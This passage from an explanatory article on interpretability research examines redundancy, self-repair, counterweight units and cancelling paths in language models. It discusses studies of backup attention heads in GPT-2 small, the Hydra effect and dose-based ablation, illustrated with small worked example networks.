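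The score is related to interactions between units. An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't account for. In the small network, removing A and R together has an effect of 1 and removing either alone has no effect, so their interaction is 1. With three primary heads, a candidate can interact with each head, with each pair and with all three. Gong and colleagues show that the change in the candidate's effect after removing S equals the sum of all these interactions. Measuring this change is efficient, but it doesn't show which primary head the candidate was backing up, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the sum.

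To test the method, they ranked the 141 heads outside the primary set and checked where the eight documented backups fell in the ranking. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

| How the heads were ranked | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
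| Best score using only the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating each head once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with the wrong primary heads | about 0.40 |

The last row is a good control. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the model. Removing those sets didn't reveal the backups, so the effect is specific to the name movers and not just a result of general damage.

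The AUC of 0.941 is less impressive than it looks. The eight heads were labeled as backups largely because their contributions changed when researchers removed the name movers, so a method that measures such changes should do well. The backups also made a combined contribution of 0.57 in the intact model, so they were not fully dormant. And because only eight of the 141 heads are backups, a method can have a high AUC and still rank several other heads near the top. Average precision, which is more sensitive to those errors, was 0.557 for conditional co-ablation and 0.098 for the best score from the intact model.

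A more direct test doesn't depend on the labels. After removing the name movers, the researchers froze the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so they couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were frozen, though the random results varied widely. The response of the top-ranked heads helped preserve the answer, although part of that response may have been weaker opposition to the answer.

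Gong and colleagues also tested whether these heads complete the circuit. They removed the name movers from the whole model and from the circuit alone, then compared how much the logit difference fell in each case. Without backups in the circuit, the two drops differed by 0.47. Adding the eight top-ranked heads reduced this gap to 0.24, slightly less than the 0.30 that remained after adding the documented backups.

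However, choosing heads by their effect after the removal did better, at 0.18. Gong and colleagues argue that those heads match the size of the response without being the right heads. To support this, they removed each selection along with the name movers and compared the result with removing the documented backups. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation were off by 0.99 in logit difference, and those chosen by the simpler ranking were off by 1.71. But eight random heads were off by only 1.24, so conditional co-ablation has a modest advantage on this measure.

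Results elsewhere support the same conclusion, but more weakly. In 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of attention head, the score correlated positively with how much each head helped to preserve the behaviour, but the average correlation was only 0.123. In eight other language models, adding the selected heads completed a circuit for repeated text better than adding random heads. In five of the eight, the selected heads also did better than the model's next-best heads of the same type, which was a tougher comparison.

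### Different neurons, the same wrong answer

Redundancy also affects what researchers can conclude when an intervention *does* change the output. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported that removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". This shows that the group matters, but removing a different group might have had the same effect.

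Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, investigated this in three smaller models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. His second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba to reach Scar. Yavuz kept the 10 or 11 questions each model could answer. For each one, he picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

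He measured the margin, the logit of the right answer's first token minus that of the intermediate answer, and counted the answer as flipped if the margin became negative. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, so he could test them all.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
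| Smallest subset that flips the *Lion King* answer | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The bottom row shows that when one group of neurons changes the answer, another group often can too, even among 12 chosen neurons. This result didn't require complicated interactions between the neurons. The sums of their individual effects explained 84–90% of the variation between subsets, although the combined effects were typically about a fifth smaller.

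Near-additive effects can still produce redundancy because the answer flips only when the margin falls below zero. Suppose two sets of neurons each lower the margin by 3 when patched. If the margin starts at 2, patching either set flips the answer. If it starts at 5, both sets must be patched. The same neurons can thus form an OR on one question and an AND on another, depending on the starting margin. Yavuz found non-overlapping subsets that could each flip the answer for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirming on new questions.

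These subsets are redundant ways to *change* the answer, but they are not redundant causes of the original answer, "Scar". The model answered "Scar" only when both subsets were left alone, so ablating either would have revealed its importance. The answer "Simba" is overdetermined, but only in the run where Yavuz patched all 12 neurons. The study comes close to the kind of case Mueller was missing, but it used small models and the experimenter created the situation.

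It is also a small preprint by a single author. Yavuz identified the non-overlapping subsets from the margin alone and didn't check what text the model would write with each one patched. He did check four small subsets for the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B. All four produced "Simba", but they had two neurons in common. Part of the effect seems to be general disruption, since patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by 85–92%.

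### Sharing the credit

Shapley values can divide credit between A₁ and A₂ when single ablations give neither any. They average what each unit adds as it joins the others, over every possible order. In the overdetermined network, whichever unit joins first raises E from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5.

The values always add up to the difference between the output with all the units and the output with none. The effects of single ablations don't always add up to this difference, since they total 0 in the overdetermined network and 2 in an AND, which is twice the actual difference.

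Shapley values also measure how much each unit matters, which can be more informative than listing which units affect which. ICNS Hamburg's *A Game Theoretical Framework for Quantifying Causes in Neural Networks*, a recorded talk, describes applying them to an echo state network, a type of recurrent network. The network had few connections, but every node could influence others, often through intermediate nodes. A yes-or-no test of influence would therefore have shown almost nothing about how the nodes differed.

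A drawback of averaging is that it can give very different networks the same values. In each network below, both units are present and E is 1.

| Network | Fall in E if one unit goes | Fall in E if both go | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination: min(1, A₁ + A₂) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Preemption: A + R | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| AND: ReLU(A₁ + A₂ − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Sum: 0.5A₁ + 0.5A₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

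Switching E off requires removing one unit from the AND network but both from the overdetermined one, yet the Shapley values are the same for both networks. Redundancy also lowers each unit's value. If ten units were each enough to bring E to 1, each would get 0.1, and a researcher who discarded everything below 0.2 would again find no causes.

An equal split seems most out of place in preemption. R gets half the credit for E although it was off, just as Billy would get half the credit for a bottle his rock never touched. Listing the separate ablation results instead of averaging them would distinguish the AND and the sum from the other two networks, but it wouldn't distinguish preemption from overdetermination, because every combination of removals has the same effect on E in both. The difference shows up only in the intact run, where A₂ is 1 and R is 0 under preemption.

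## Whether components compensate or merely stop opposing

When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, the combined contribution of eight other heads to the correct name rose by 1.11. A head's contribution can rise because it takes over what the removed heads did, as the label "backup" implies, or merely because it was subtracting from the answer and now subtracts less. Researchers call both "self-repair", because in both cases the ablation does less damage than the removed component's direct effect would suggest.

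### Two networks with the same amount of repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the quantity as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Suppose a unit A has an activation of 1, and the output E depends on A and one of two other components. The first is a reserve, R = ReLU(1 − 2A), which is zero unless A falls below 0.5. The second is a counterweight, N = −0.4A, which reduces the output whenever A is on.

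- With the reserve, E = A + 0.4R
- With the counterweight, E = A + N

Setting A to 0 removes a direct contribution of 1 from each network. The output falls from 1 to 0.4 in the network with the reserve and from 0.6 to 0 in the one with the counterweight. Both outputs fall by 0.6, which is 0.4 less than the direct contribution, so the self-repair is 0.4 in both networks, although nothing switched on in the second. The table shows what happens if we lower A in steps.

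| A | 0.4R | Self-repair with the reserve | N | Self-repair with the counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | −0.4 | – |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Full ablation shows only the last row, where the two networks agree. They differ in the intact run, where the counterweight already subtracts 0.4. They also differ when A is reduced slightly, which changes N immediately but leaves R at zero.

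The difference affects how to interpret an ablation. With the reserve, A supplies the whole intact output of 1, so the fall of 0.6 understates its contribution. With the counterweight, the intact output is only 0.6, and the fall accounts for all of it. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to remove a behaviour from a model, because only the reserve keeps part of the behaviour going after A is removed.

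### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named self-repair after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and compared the layer's direct effect on the model's top answer with its total effect.

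They expected the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation should also damage later layers that rely on the missing output. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

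Some of that response came from late MLP layers, which tended to lower the logit of the model's top answer and did so less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was removed. McGrath and colleagues used a pair of equations much like the two small networks to separate this reduced "erasure" from true self-repair, and they measured how the balance between the two changed with depth. Compensation was most predictable after ablations at layer 23 of 32, where the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the downstream response. Almost all of the response there came from MLP layers erasing less.

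Attention layers responded more strongly to earlier ablations, but an attention layer's output is a sum over its heads. The sum could rise because helpful heads wrote more or because opposing heads wrote less. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small has both kinds, a name mover head and head 10.7, which suppresses copied words.

It is puzzling that a model would repair damage it never suffers in use. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself might occasionally break components and so reward robustness. Counterweights are much less puzzling, because they need a purpose only in the intact model.

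### Noise, normalisation and erasure

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. In their main experiment, they replaced each head's output in Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text, across a million tokens. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, and so did heads in several other models.

On average, later components made up for only part of the loss from ablating a head, and the amount varied widely. For the same head, they might restore almost nothing on one token and more than was lost on another, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single clean mechanism was unlikely to explain this repair.

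One mechanism they identified, normalisation, involves no change in any other component's output. Ablating a head often shrinks the final residual stream, which lowers the factor that the model divides it by from S to S′ and enlarges everything that remains. If all the other outputs stay fixed,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% rescaling repairs 0.29 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

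Among the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the ratio exceeded 1 for 91% under resample ablation and for all of them under zero ablation. The size of the repair therefore depends on what the researcher substitutes for the head's output. This kind of repair is more like removing opposition than activating a backup, because the head was already shrinking the other components' contributions by enlarging the denominator.

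Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to a small set of MLP neurons that erase a head's output. Ablating the head makes these neurons erase less, which they call "anti-erasure". The neurons responsible vary between prompts. They also speculate that each layer refines the current prediction, in which case an ablation would leave more for later layers to correct.

### Treating an ablation as a dose

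Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have a single explanation, which is that later components already oppose the signal that the researcher removes. They varied the strength of the signal because an ordinary ablation compares only two points, before and after, and so can't distinguish a gradual response from a sudden one.

The study tested four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on judging whether a statement is true or false. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, the study identified a "core" of one or two neurons. Replacing the core's activation with its value on the partner statement removed 53–57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

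The dose is a position on a scale set by the two statements:

dose = (v − m) / (a − m)

Here a is the core's normal activation on the statement, m is the midpoint between that and its activation on the partner, and v is the activation the researcher sets. A dose of +1 leaves the core unchanged, 0 removes the difference in its activation between the two statements, and −1 swaps the two activations. Any ablation of the core corresponds to some dose. Suppose the core's activation is 3 on one statement and 1 on its partner, so m is 2, and the core's average activation over a sample is 2.5.

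| Intervention | Value | Dose on the statement with 3 | Dose on the statement with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Midpoint | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | +2 |

Neither standard ablation deletes the signal. Mean ablation halves it on one statement and reverses it at half strength on the other. Zero ablation reverses it at double strength on one statement and doubles it on the other. If the two activations were 3 and 2.8, zero ablation of the first would be a dose of −29. Uncontrolled doses like these could explain some of the noise in earlier studies, but the scale requires a partner prompt, which a random token of ordinary text doesn't have.

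To measure what a later unit contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another:

1. They set the core to the chosen dose on the original statement. On the partner, they apply the same rule, which puts the core equally far from the midpoint on the other side.
2. They record the later unit's activation in the partner's run.
3. They rerun the original statement at the same dose, put the recorded activation into the later unit, and measure how far the preference for the right verdict falls.

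That fall is the unit's contribution, which is negative if the unit was opposing the right verdict. They then fit a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

"Own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information about which statement is true. γ (gamma) measures how that contribution changes with the core's signal. A unit with negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with positive γ is called a relay because it passes the signal on.

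Of 81 units downstream of the core, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +0.5 and −0.5. The typical prediction was off by 9% of the unit's range, and the lines explained 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model.

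The response also has a basis in the weights. A unit's line tends to be steeper the more closely its incoming weights line up with what the core writes (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models). This alignment doesn't predict whether the unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it predicts the unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts steepness. Before instruction tuning, the four models show the same kind of response, so the tuning didn't create it.

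Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the units that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because deleting an activation usually shrinks the residual stream, while swapping one may not.

### What the straight lines leave open

The study is limited to one type of question, with one answer position. The researchers also chose the 81 units because their outgoing weights promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsity. They chose them before running any doses, so the results didn't influence the choice, but the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about a model's units in general.

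The lines also hold only over a limited range. Beyond a dose of −1, the core takes values it doesn't have on either statement, and most units no longer follow their lines. The table shows one strong counterweight in Qwen, neuron 13033 in layer 27, averaged over true and false statements.

| Dose | Contribution predicted by the line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2.95 | −2.87 |
| −1 | −0.63 | −0.51 |
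| −3 | +1.70 | +3.08 |
| −5 | +4.02 | +4.20 |
| −7 | +6.34 | +4.37 |

The response first grows faster than the line and then flattens. At a dose of −3, the core pushes strongly for the wrong verdict, so a neuron that opposes the core now supports the right one. The change of sign therefore doesn't mean that the neuron has stopped opposing the core.

Even within the range from +1 to −1, the fit doesn't show that the true response is a straight line. At the held-out doses, joining neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve had an even smaller error. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the response is smooth and roughly linear.

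A more serious problem is that the nested measurement can hide a threshold. We can apply it to the two small networks, with A = 1 on the original prompt and A = 0 on its partner:

| Dose | A on the original / partner | 0.4R on the original / partner | Score of the reserve | N on the original / partner | Score of the counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 / 0 | −0.4 |
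| +0.5 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0 / 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 / −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 | −0.2 / −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.2 / 0 | +0.2 | −0.1 / −0.3 | +0.2 |
| −1 | 0 / 1 | 0.4 / 0 | +0.4 | 0 / −0.4 | +0.4 |

Both companions have an own value of 0 and a γ of −0.4, so the method would classify both as counterweights. The reserve is off in the intact model, but it still counts as opposing the answer there because the method compares it with the partner prompt, where it is on. The bend in the ReLU doesn't show up in the scores because each score subtracts one prompt's value from the other's.

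Testing at the held-out doses would reveal some other thresholds. If the reserve were ReLU(1 − 4A), which is active only when A is below 0.25, its score would be 0 at doses of +0.5, 0 and −0.5. A line through the three fitted doses would then be off by a quarter of the range at the held-out doses. The typical error of 9% is evidence that most units don't have thresholds that far from the midpoint, but it isn't evidence against thresholds near the midpoint.

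Averaging can smooth out thresholds too. Each point on the lines is a mean over 478 to 598 pairs of statements. If a unit switched on suddenly in every pair, but at a different dose in each, its average response would still rise gradually.

The fact that the connection existed before the ablation doesn't settle the matter either. An ablation leaves the weights unchanged, so every response to it depends on connections that were already there. The reserve, for example, takes A as input through a fixed weight of −2. It differs from a counterweight in whether the connection affects the output in the intact run.

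### Dormant backups and standing opposition

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, using two of the name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, as the core. This was a useful check because other researchers had chosen the circuit's heads. Ten of the heads were in later layers, where the intervention could affect them. Seven of these behaved as counterweights, including five that Wang and colleagues had labelled backup name movers.

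Two of the remaining three heads barely responded. The third, 11.10, is one of the two heads that lower the correct name, and its response was curved. Much of the core's effect on 11.10 went through 10.7. When the researchers held 10.7 at its swapped value, 11.10's response became nearly straight and its slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27.

The case for standing opposition is strongest for 10.7. Its γ was −0.89, nearly three times the combined γ of the five backups (−0.31). Earlier studies had also measured it lowering the correct name's logit in the intact model, so the evidence that it opposes the answer doesn't depend on the dose experiment.

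"Merely stopped opposing" describes the backups less well, because the combined effect of the eight that Gong and colleagues studied was already to raise the correct name's logit in the intact model. A head can raise that logit and still have a negative γ if it raises it less when the name movers are strong. Removing the name movers then makes the head raise the logit more, which is closer to what people mean by a backup.

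A unit can also be "dormant" without waiting behind a threshold. In the formula from Gong and colleagues' proof, q + (1 − q) × b, a backup b with an activation of 1 contributes 1 − q. If q, which marks the presence of the primary heads, could take values between 0 and 1, lowering it from 1 to 0.9 would raise that contribution from 0 to 0.1. The backup would respond linearly even though it is completely dormant at q = 1.

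Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral appears to be a unit like this. Its fitted line is 0.095 − 0.093 × dose, so it contributes only 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 once the core's signal is gone. Ablating it in the intact model would probably make it look irrelevant, as Gong and colleagues warn, even though its response shows no sign of a sudden switch.

The two descriptions therefore conflict less than they seem to. "Dormant" describes a unit's contribution when the main component is at full strength, and γ describes how that contribution changes as the main component weakens. A researcher would have to weaken the main component in small steps on a single prompt to find out whether a particular backup has a threshold, recording the backup's own output without subtracting its output on a partner prompt.

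### Layers that oppose the layer before

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) did something similar with whole layers in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They first used about 100,000 tokens of text to compare what different layers write to the residual stream when nobody intervenes. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

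In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. If two such layers write vectors of equal length, the later one removes about a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other. The opposition was clearest in the first two-thirds of each model, and MLP layers seemed to account for most of it.

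Training produces this pattern. It was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training, began to appear by 21%, and grew stronger afterwards.

The negative similarities alone don't show that one layer responds to the other, since both might respond to something earlier. Patrawala and colleagues therefore rescaled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input, from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. The individual tokens they plotted showed the same trend, which is better evidence of a graded response than an average over prompts would be.

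When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's contribution entirely, the similarity often became positive, especially in early layers, so the next layer supplied some of what was missing. The output of a pure counterweight like N would only have gone to zero. But a layer that also has some positive output of its own in that direction could cross zero with a purely linear response, so the result doesn't require a reserve that switches on. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a whole layer's contribution puts the model in a state it never reaches in normal use, and that a separate repair mechanism may be responsible.

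These layers are probably not the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, although seven heads in that model behaved as counterweights. In the other models, the strongest counterweights were often several layers after the core.

Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to small changes in its input along different directions, to find out what it removes. A value of −1 means the layer cancels the whole change, 0 means it leaves the change alone, and 0.5 means it adds half as much again. For neighbouring layers that opposed each other, the values along the earlier layer's strongest directions clustered near −1 and 0.5. For other neighbouring layers, they clustered near 0. The later layer in an opposing pair therefore cancels some parts of what it receives and strengthens others, rather than shrinking everything equally.

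They suggest that one layer proposes several interpretations and the next, with more context, rejects the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove all but the one for millions. They haven't tested this. Whatever the purpose, if a direction has a value of −1, the next layer cancels what the earlier layer writes there. When the earlier layer writes 1, the next writes −1, and the total is 0. When the earlier layer's contribution is removed, the next layer has nothing to cancel, and the total is still 0. Ablation therefore shows no effect along that direction, even though no later component has made up for a loss.

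## Chains and paths whose effects cancel

When a layer fully cancels what the previous one wrote, the total depends on the later layer, which depends on the earlier one, but the total doesn't depend on the earlier one. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive. This is awkward for explaining a model as a chain of components, and for Lewis, who counted anything at the start of a chain of dependence as a cause of what comes at the end.

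### The boulder and the hiker

Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, discusses an example from Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks, and it passes just over his head. He survived because he ducked, and he ducked because of the boulder. But his survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since without it he would not have been in danger.

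A network with the same structure has an input A and three other units:

- H = A
- T = ReLU(A − H)
- E = ReLU(1 − T)

A represents the boulder, H the ducking, T the remaining threat and E the survival, with E = ReLU(1 − ReLU(A − H)). When A is 1, H is 1, T is 0 and E is 1. Setting H to 0 raises T to 1 and lowers E to 0, so E depends on H by double prevention. Setting A to 0 also sets H to 0, so T stays at 0 and E stays at 1.

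Dependence can also fail to carry over when there is only one path. In a story that Hitchcock takes from the philosopher Michael McDermott, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist's right hand, so he presses a detonator with his left. The explosion depends on his pressing the detonator, and his pressing it with his left hand depends on the bite, but the bomb would have exploded without the bite too. Let D be 1 if the dog bites and 0 if it doesn't, and let P = 1 + D, where 0 means no press, 1 a press with the right hand and 2 a press with the left. The explosion is E = min(1, P). The bite raises P from 1 to 2, but E changes only if P falls to 0.

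In this case, the first unit changes the second only within a range where the third doesn't respond, so nothing cancels. Hitchcock calls this a failure of composition.

### When a chain of dependences is safe

Mueller argues that dependence will usually not be transitive in neural networks. He relies on two sets of conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. As Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, sets up the problem, B depends on A and C depends on B in a particular situation, and we want to know whether C depends on A. It does if there is some other value a′ of A such that

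1. setting A to a′ gives B some value b′, and
2. setting A to a′ and B to b′ together changes C.

Halpern's other set of conditions is easier to check in advance. C depends on A if

1. for every value that B can take, some value of A produces it, and
2. B lies on every path from A to C.

The hiker network satisfies only the first of these, because T also receives input directly from A. The dog bite satisfies only the second, because the terrorist presses the button whether or not the dog bites.

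Mueller thinks a network will rarely satisfy either set of conditions. Many neurons influence B at once, so A alone is unlikely to determine B's value. If B is one of n neurons in a layer between A and C, there are n paths from A to C through that layer, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. He makes an exception for a bottleneck, where all of A's influence must pass through B. The whole residual stream is a bottleneck, but it is much harder to interpret than a single neuron.

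The first part of this argument doesn't work. Halpern states his conditions for one fixed context, which for a network means one input. All the neurons that A doesn't affect then have fixed values, so setting A to a′ gives B a definite value, however many other neurons also influence it. The only requirement left is that C changes. Halpern also proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for C to depend on A, so they don't show how often it does.

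The second part is right that single units are rarely bottlenecks, but these conditions are sufficient, not necessary. Halpern points out that effects along several paths can cancel but need not. If they don't cancel exactly, and no function along the paths is flat, C will depend on A at least slightly.

The exception for bottlenecks also needs a restriction. The residual stream lies on every path, but one attention head can't give it every possible value. Suppose the head writes only to the first entry of the stream, and everything later that affects a certain logit reads only the second entry. Then, as in the dog bite example, the stream depends on the head and the logit depends on the stream, but the logit doesn't depend on the head.

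Mueller has a better argument about the size of effects. A may strongly affect B, and B may strongly affect C, while A barely affects C. For example, suppose B = A and C = B − 0.9A. Raising B by 1 with A held fixed raises C by 1, but raising A by 1 raises C by only 0.1. A researcher who keeps only units with an effect of at least 0.2 on C would discard A. Mueller therefore recommends reading each connection in a circuit as a claim about only the two units it joins, and assuming nothing about units that aren't directly connected. This advice is sensible even if dependence rarely disappears completely.

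### Two paths with opposite signs

The simplest complete cancellation has two equations:

- B = A
- E = A − B

When A = 1, B is 1 and E is 0. Setting A to 0 also sets B to 0, so E stays at 0 and A's total effect is zero. If we hold B at 1 while setting A to 0, E falls to −1, so A has a direct effect of 1, which B cancels completely. Ablating B raises E to 1, so an experimenter who tests one unit at a time would find B but miss A.

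Cancellation is a familiar problem in causal discovery, where statisticians try to infer a causal graph from data. They usually assume "faithfulness", which means that variables are independent only if the structure of the graph makes them so. (In interpretability the same word has another meaning, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.)

For example, let B = A + n, where n is noise independent of A. Then E = A − B = −n, so E is independent of A even though A feeds E directly. A and E are each correlated with B, and once we know B, learning A also tells us E. We would see the same pattern if A and E were separate causes of B. An algorithm that assumes faithfulness would therefore leave out the arrow from A to E and reverse the one from B to E.

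In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock discusses a medical example from Hesslow (1976). Birth control pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots), but they also prevent pregnancy, another risk factor for thrombosis. Among fertile, sexually active women under 35 who don't smoke, the pills lowered the risk overall. Suppose that in a group of 10,000 women the pills directly cause 2 cases and prevent pregnancies that would have caused 5. The net effect is 3 fewer cases. If those pregnancies would have caused only 2, the pills would not change the number of cases, and faithfulness would fail.

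Hitchcock thinks that the net effect and the effect along each path are equally legitimate causal notions with different uses. A woman deciding whether to take the pill needs to know the net effect. A manufacturer trying to make a safer pill needs to know the direct effect, because it may be possible to remove it and still prevent pregnancy. Likewise, ablating A in the network leaves E unchanged, but cutting only A's direct connection to E lowers E by 1.

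Regulation can make effects cancel exactly. In Halpern's example, hot weather raises body temperature, the body responds by cooling itself, and the temperature returns to normal. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence. If B = A and E = A − wB, the total effect of A on E is 1 − w, which is zero only when w is exactly 1. This defence assumes that nothing adjusts w.

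If a model predicts better when E doesn't respond to A, training will push A's total effect on E towards zero, which it can do by shrinking the direct connection or strengthening a canceller. Training can also leave large contributions that offset each other, because they needn't increase prediction error. If B = A, then (1 + k)A − kB equals A for every k, so the prediction error is the same whether k is 0 or 10. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would favour a small k but wouldn't necessarily remove the cancellation.

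Near-cancellation does occur in trained models. In Wang's smallest model, the writers and cancellers offset each other almost exactly on average. But Wang picked those heads because they supported or opposed the right label, so we can't use them to estimate how often two arbitrary paths cancel. Patrawala and colleagues found widespread opposition between neighbouring layers, but on average it amounts to only about a fifth. Partial cancellation therefore seems common, but we don't yet know how often single units cancel each other almost completely.

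### Changing one path at a time

A path-specific effect is the change in the output when chosen paths carry a changed value and every other path carries the original value. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the name movers, measures these effects.

We can calculate them in both small networks, starting from A = 1 and replacing it with 0.

| Where the change travels | Change in E, with E = A − B | Change in E in the hiker network |
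|---|---|---|
| Direct path only | −1 | 0 |
| Path through B or H only | +1 | −1 |
| Both paths | 0 | 0 |

The two path effects add up to the total effect in the first network but not in the hiker network. Removing the boulder only from the direct path makes no difference, because the hiker still ducks. Removing it only from the path through H is fatal, because he doesn't duck and the boulder still comes.

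That last intervention is strange, because T receives A as 1 while H receives it as 0. For the hiker, this would mean that the boulder is a metre from his head although it never fell. Hitchcock thinks this possibility is too far-fetched to support the claim that the boulder saved the hiker's life. In a network the experiment is easy, but no input produces this combination of values. Path patching can show what each path carries, but not what would happen if A were missing.

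It also requires the researcher to choose the paths. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or skip the layer. That gives 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion, even without counting MLP layers or different token positions. Wang and colleagues kept the search manageable by working backwards from the logits. But a search that continues only through components with a large effect on the output can miss the steps that produced an important component.

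### A succession feature with no inputs

Mueller found an example of this in Pythia-70M, a small language model. In earlier work, Marks, Mueller and others had studied how the model continues numbered lists, such as predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Using features from sparse autoencoders, they found one mechanism that copied earlier parts of the list and another that promoted the next item in a sequence. The second mechanism depended on a "succession" feature in layer 3, but that feature had no incoming connections in the circuit, so the circuit didn't explain how the model had recognised a sequence.

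Mueller repeated the search, but looked for features that affected the activation of the succession feature rather than the model's prediction. There were nearly 600,000 features, so he used a method based on integrated gradients to estimate the effect of setting each one to zero, and kept those whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold.

The new circuit contained features and connections that the old one lacked. Some layer-0 features for particular numbers fed layer-1 features for lists of numbers in any order, which fed layer-2 features for increasing sequences. In another chain, features for all commas led to features for commas in lists of numbers. From these inputs, Mueller concluded that the succession feature responded mainly to numbers and less to other kinds of sequence.

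This shows that a circuit can leave out important steps when researchers judge every feature by its effect on the output. But the missing features may have had small effects on the prediction rather than cancelling ones, and a threshold for changes in an activation isn't comparable to one for changes in a prediction. This is also a single example, and Mueller worked out what each feature detected by inspecting it himself.

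Adding every local influence would make a circuit unreadable. Mueller's search also found features for citations that contain a number, which probably reflect the texts in that sample more than the way the model continues lists. He suggests using more varied texts to filter them out. He thinks the features that directly affect the output may be enough for someone who only wants to edit or prune the model.

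### When a component's effect depends on the rest of the model

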